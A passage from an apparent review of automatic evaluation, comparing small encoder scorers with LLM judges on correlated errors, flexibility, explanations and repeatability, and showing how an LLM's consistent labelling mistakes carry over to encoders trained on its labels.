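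A cascade also can't correct an error that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and the Decider with three of the cheaper LLM judges on essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had scored against written criteria. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Cascades built from these judges mainly reduced cost. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, they beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

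### Flexibility, explanation and repeatability

An LLM judge needs only a new prompt to measure something different, while an encoder usually needs new labels and more training. Training one small encoder to cover many criteria can also reduce accuracy. TinyRM's all-domain model scored 11 points below its three specialists. But a model doesn't need to generate text to be this flexible, since Jev accepts new criteria with each request.

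An LLM judge can explain its verdict, which helps people find mistakes in a rubric or a dataset, although the explanation may not be the real reason. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, objects that Jev returns only a number, which could hide bias. When he asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a good city, it rated wealthy Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest. Ordinary encoder scorers have the same drawback. Those that label tokens, such as xCOMET and LettuceDetect, at least show where an error is, but not why it is an error.

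A downloaded encoder gives practically the same score every time if the checkpoint, software and numerical precision stay the same. Hosted models are harder to keep fixed. Li and colleagues sent Jev 96 repeated requests and no verdict changed, but rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 verdicts. Between two rounds of data collection, 7 of Jev's 350 verdicts on JudgeBench changed. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of an open generative judge, so repeatability is an argument against hosted services more than against LLM judges in general.

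### What an encoder inherits from an LLM's labels

An LLM can label a million training examples far more cheaply than people can, but the encoder learns to predict the LLM's labels, including the wrong ones. Consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, as they do with human ratings.

Suppose that, given a text, an answer is correct with probability *p*, and that the LLM gives the wrong label with probability *e*. An encoder trained with cross-entropy approaches

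*p*′ = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*).

If *e* is 0.025 for every text, an answer that is certain to be correct gets 0.975 instead of 1, and an answer at 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no verdict changes at the usual threshold. But suppose the LLM always accepts answers with the wrong unit, such as 5 miles for 5 kilometres. For those answers *e* is 1 and *p* is 0, so *p*′ is 1, and the encoder learns to accept them with full confidence. Adding training data labelled by the same LLM won't correct this mistake, and testing against that LLM's labels won't reveal it.

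Wrong labels can also change which scorer looks better. On 240 answers that Li and colleagues checked against evidence, Jev appeared to beat GPT-6 by 87.5% to 86.7%. Both models disagreed with the labels on 26 of these answers, but a human check found 24 of those labels wrong. With corrected labels, GPT-6 led by 98.3% to 95.8%.

A second LLM is a weak check on the first one's labels if both make the same errors. In Gehrmann's test on SEAHORSE, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, while human raters agreed with one another on 73%. The LLMs may simply be more consistent than people, but their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right. Gehrmann also notes that researchers often use metrics to create training data for reward models but give little attention to which metrics they use.

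An LLM's preferences can pass through several models. PairRM, for example, learned partly from one LLM's choices. It then labelled training data for generators, and another LLM judged those generators. If both LLMs prefer a certain style, part of the generators' measured improvement may come from that style.

*Commit or Abstain?* describes letting one model reason before it answers, then training a single-pass model on the first model's final answers. This should reduce mistakes in the labels, but a small encoder may be unable to reproduce the reasoning in one pass. It could instead learn surface patterns that often go with the right answer, such as a confident or detailed style.

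People therefore need to check some labels. A random sample estimates the overall error rate, but it can easily miss a consistent mistake on a rare kind of answer. If 0.5% of answers have the wrong unit, a sample of 400 will contain only about two. It is better to add separate samples of the kinds of answers most likely to be mislabeled, such as those with units, long explanations or unusual formats.
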